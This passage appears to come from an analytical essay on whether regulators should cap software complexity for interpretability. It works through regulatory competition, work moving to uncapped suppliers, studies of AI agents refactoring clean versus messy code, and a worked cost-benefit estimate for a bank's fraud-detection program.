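A company that volunteers alone loses 3 million, but a rule that binds both companies costs each only 1 million. Each company earns more by not reading, whatever the other does, so a voluntary agreement would be fragile.

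Countries face a similar problem. A government could cap all software that its own companies write, but foreign rivals could then undercut them. Before Basel I, banks said their Japanese competitors were doing this to them. The government could instead cap all software that people use in the country, wherever it comes from. Domestic companies would then compete on equal terms at home, but customers might get some foreign products late or not at all.

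Companies may also object to a cap because complexity protects their profits. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if an interpretable model replaced its own. Courts would lose nothing by replacing COMPAS with three free rules that are just as accurate. A regulator shouldn't count the company's lost income as a cost to society, except where companies need the prospect of such income to fund useful new tools.

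### Work that moves outside the cap

A cap protects people less if the work moves to builders it doesn't cover. After banks faced stricter rules, some of their lending moved to private credit funds, which had to raise a lot of money first. Software work can move more easily, because an employee with an AI agent can write a program that no inspector knows about.

Suppose 100 companies each run a system with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. We would expect two failures a year. A cap that halved the risk would reduce this to one. But if 30 of the companies switched to uncapped suppliers whose systems still had a 2% risk, we would expect 1.3. If those suppliers were less careful and their systems had a 4% risk, we would expect 1.9, almost as many as without the cap.

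The bank in the earlier example could avoid a cap on its own fraud program by renting one from a foreign supplier. It would send the supplier each payment's details and get back "delay" or "send". The bank's own code would be short and clear, but nobody at the bank could explain a decision. A regulator could prevent this by applying the cap to any system that delays a bank's payments, no matter who built it. The supplier might then refuse to show its code, and the bank would have to find another supplier or build its own program.

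### What a cap could save

Keeping code clean may help the AI agents that later change it. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) asked AI models to reorganize programs without changing what they did, then checked whether the programs still passed their tests. It classed the programs as "healthy" or "unhealthy" using a metric based on warning signs in the code. One model, Qwen, broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the unhealthy ones. Across five medium-sized models, the failure rate was roughly 15 to 30% lower for healthy code.

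Claude Sonnet, which passed more tests than the other models shown, broke 13% of healthy programs and 16% of unhealthy ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Better models may therefore gain less from clean code. The metric also doesn't show whether people understand the code better, so a cap might help people but not agents, or the reverse.

Keeping code clean from the start may take less work than having agents repair it later. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) compared agents guided by the same kind of metric with agents given only a basic prompt. For code that scored 9, a good score, guidance raised the rate of successful improvements by 26 to 34 percentage points. For code that scored 5, guidance raised the rate by 1 point in C++ but lowered it by 8 in Java and 25 in Python, because the guided agents attempted bigger changes and broke more programs. These figures are estimates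 from a statistical model, and the study included few programs with very low scores.

Simple models can also require much less computation. The interpretable heart-disease model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the black-box models took about 19 minutes on a specialized processor.

Understanding a program may save more time in maintenance than it takes, provided the program lasts long enough. If a team fixes 300 faults a year and understanding the code saves three hours on each, it saves 900 hours a year and recovers the 1,950 hours of reading in a little over two years. But Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's view that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, and that Rust is expendable. A team that replaces its code every year would never recover the time spent reading it. It would do better to study what lasts from one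 version to the next, such as the requirements, the tests and the overall structure.

### When a cap is worth its cost

We can decide whether a cap is worthwhile by comparing its yearly cost with the losses it prevents. Here is an invented estimate for the bank's fraud program.

| Effect of the cap | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A simpler program misses 2% of the 50 million in fraud that the complex one stops | 1,000,000 |
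| Engineers spend 500 hours studying and testing the program, at 100 an hour | 50,000 |
| An update that would stop 300,000 of fraud a week arrives four weeks late | 1,200,000 |
| Maintenance becomes cheaper | −250,000 |
| Net cost | 2,000,000 |

Suppose a serious failure would cost the bank and its customers 400 million. The cap is worth having if:

fall in yearly failure probability × loss from a failure > yearly cost of the cap

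Dividing 2 million by 400 million gives 0.5%, so the cap must reduce the annual probability of failure by at least 0.5 percentage points, for example from 1.5% to 1%.

Researchers have measured some of these quantities better than others. The studies of interpretable models give a range for the loss of accuracy, and the code-review figures give a rough reading time. The experiments with AI agents suggest that clean code prevents some mistakes, but they don't estimate how much this saves. A bank could estimate the cost of delay from its own fraud records. The fall in failure probability is much harder to estimate, because the comprehension experiments measured how well people explain, repair and extend code, not whether systems fail less often when people understand them.

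Serious failures are also too rare for a small study to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly rate of serious failures from 1.5% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to follow about 7,700 systems with a cap and 7,700 without one for a year.

A cap could also pay for itself without preventing any failures if people who understand the system can stop the damage sooner. If a system has a 1% chance of failing each year and a failure would lose 400 million, the expected loss is 4 million a year. Engineers who could halve the damage would save an expected 2 million a year, enough to cover the whole cost of the cap. Researchers could test this more cheaply by planting faults in copies of real systems and timing the repairs.

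The answer also depends on whose losses we count. If the bank paid the full 2 million a year but would suffer only 100 million of the damage, the cap would have to lower the probability of failure by 2 percentage points for the bank to break even. That probability is only 1.5%, so even a cap that prevented every failure would cost the bank more than it saved the bank, although it would save the bank and its customers a combined 6 million a year.
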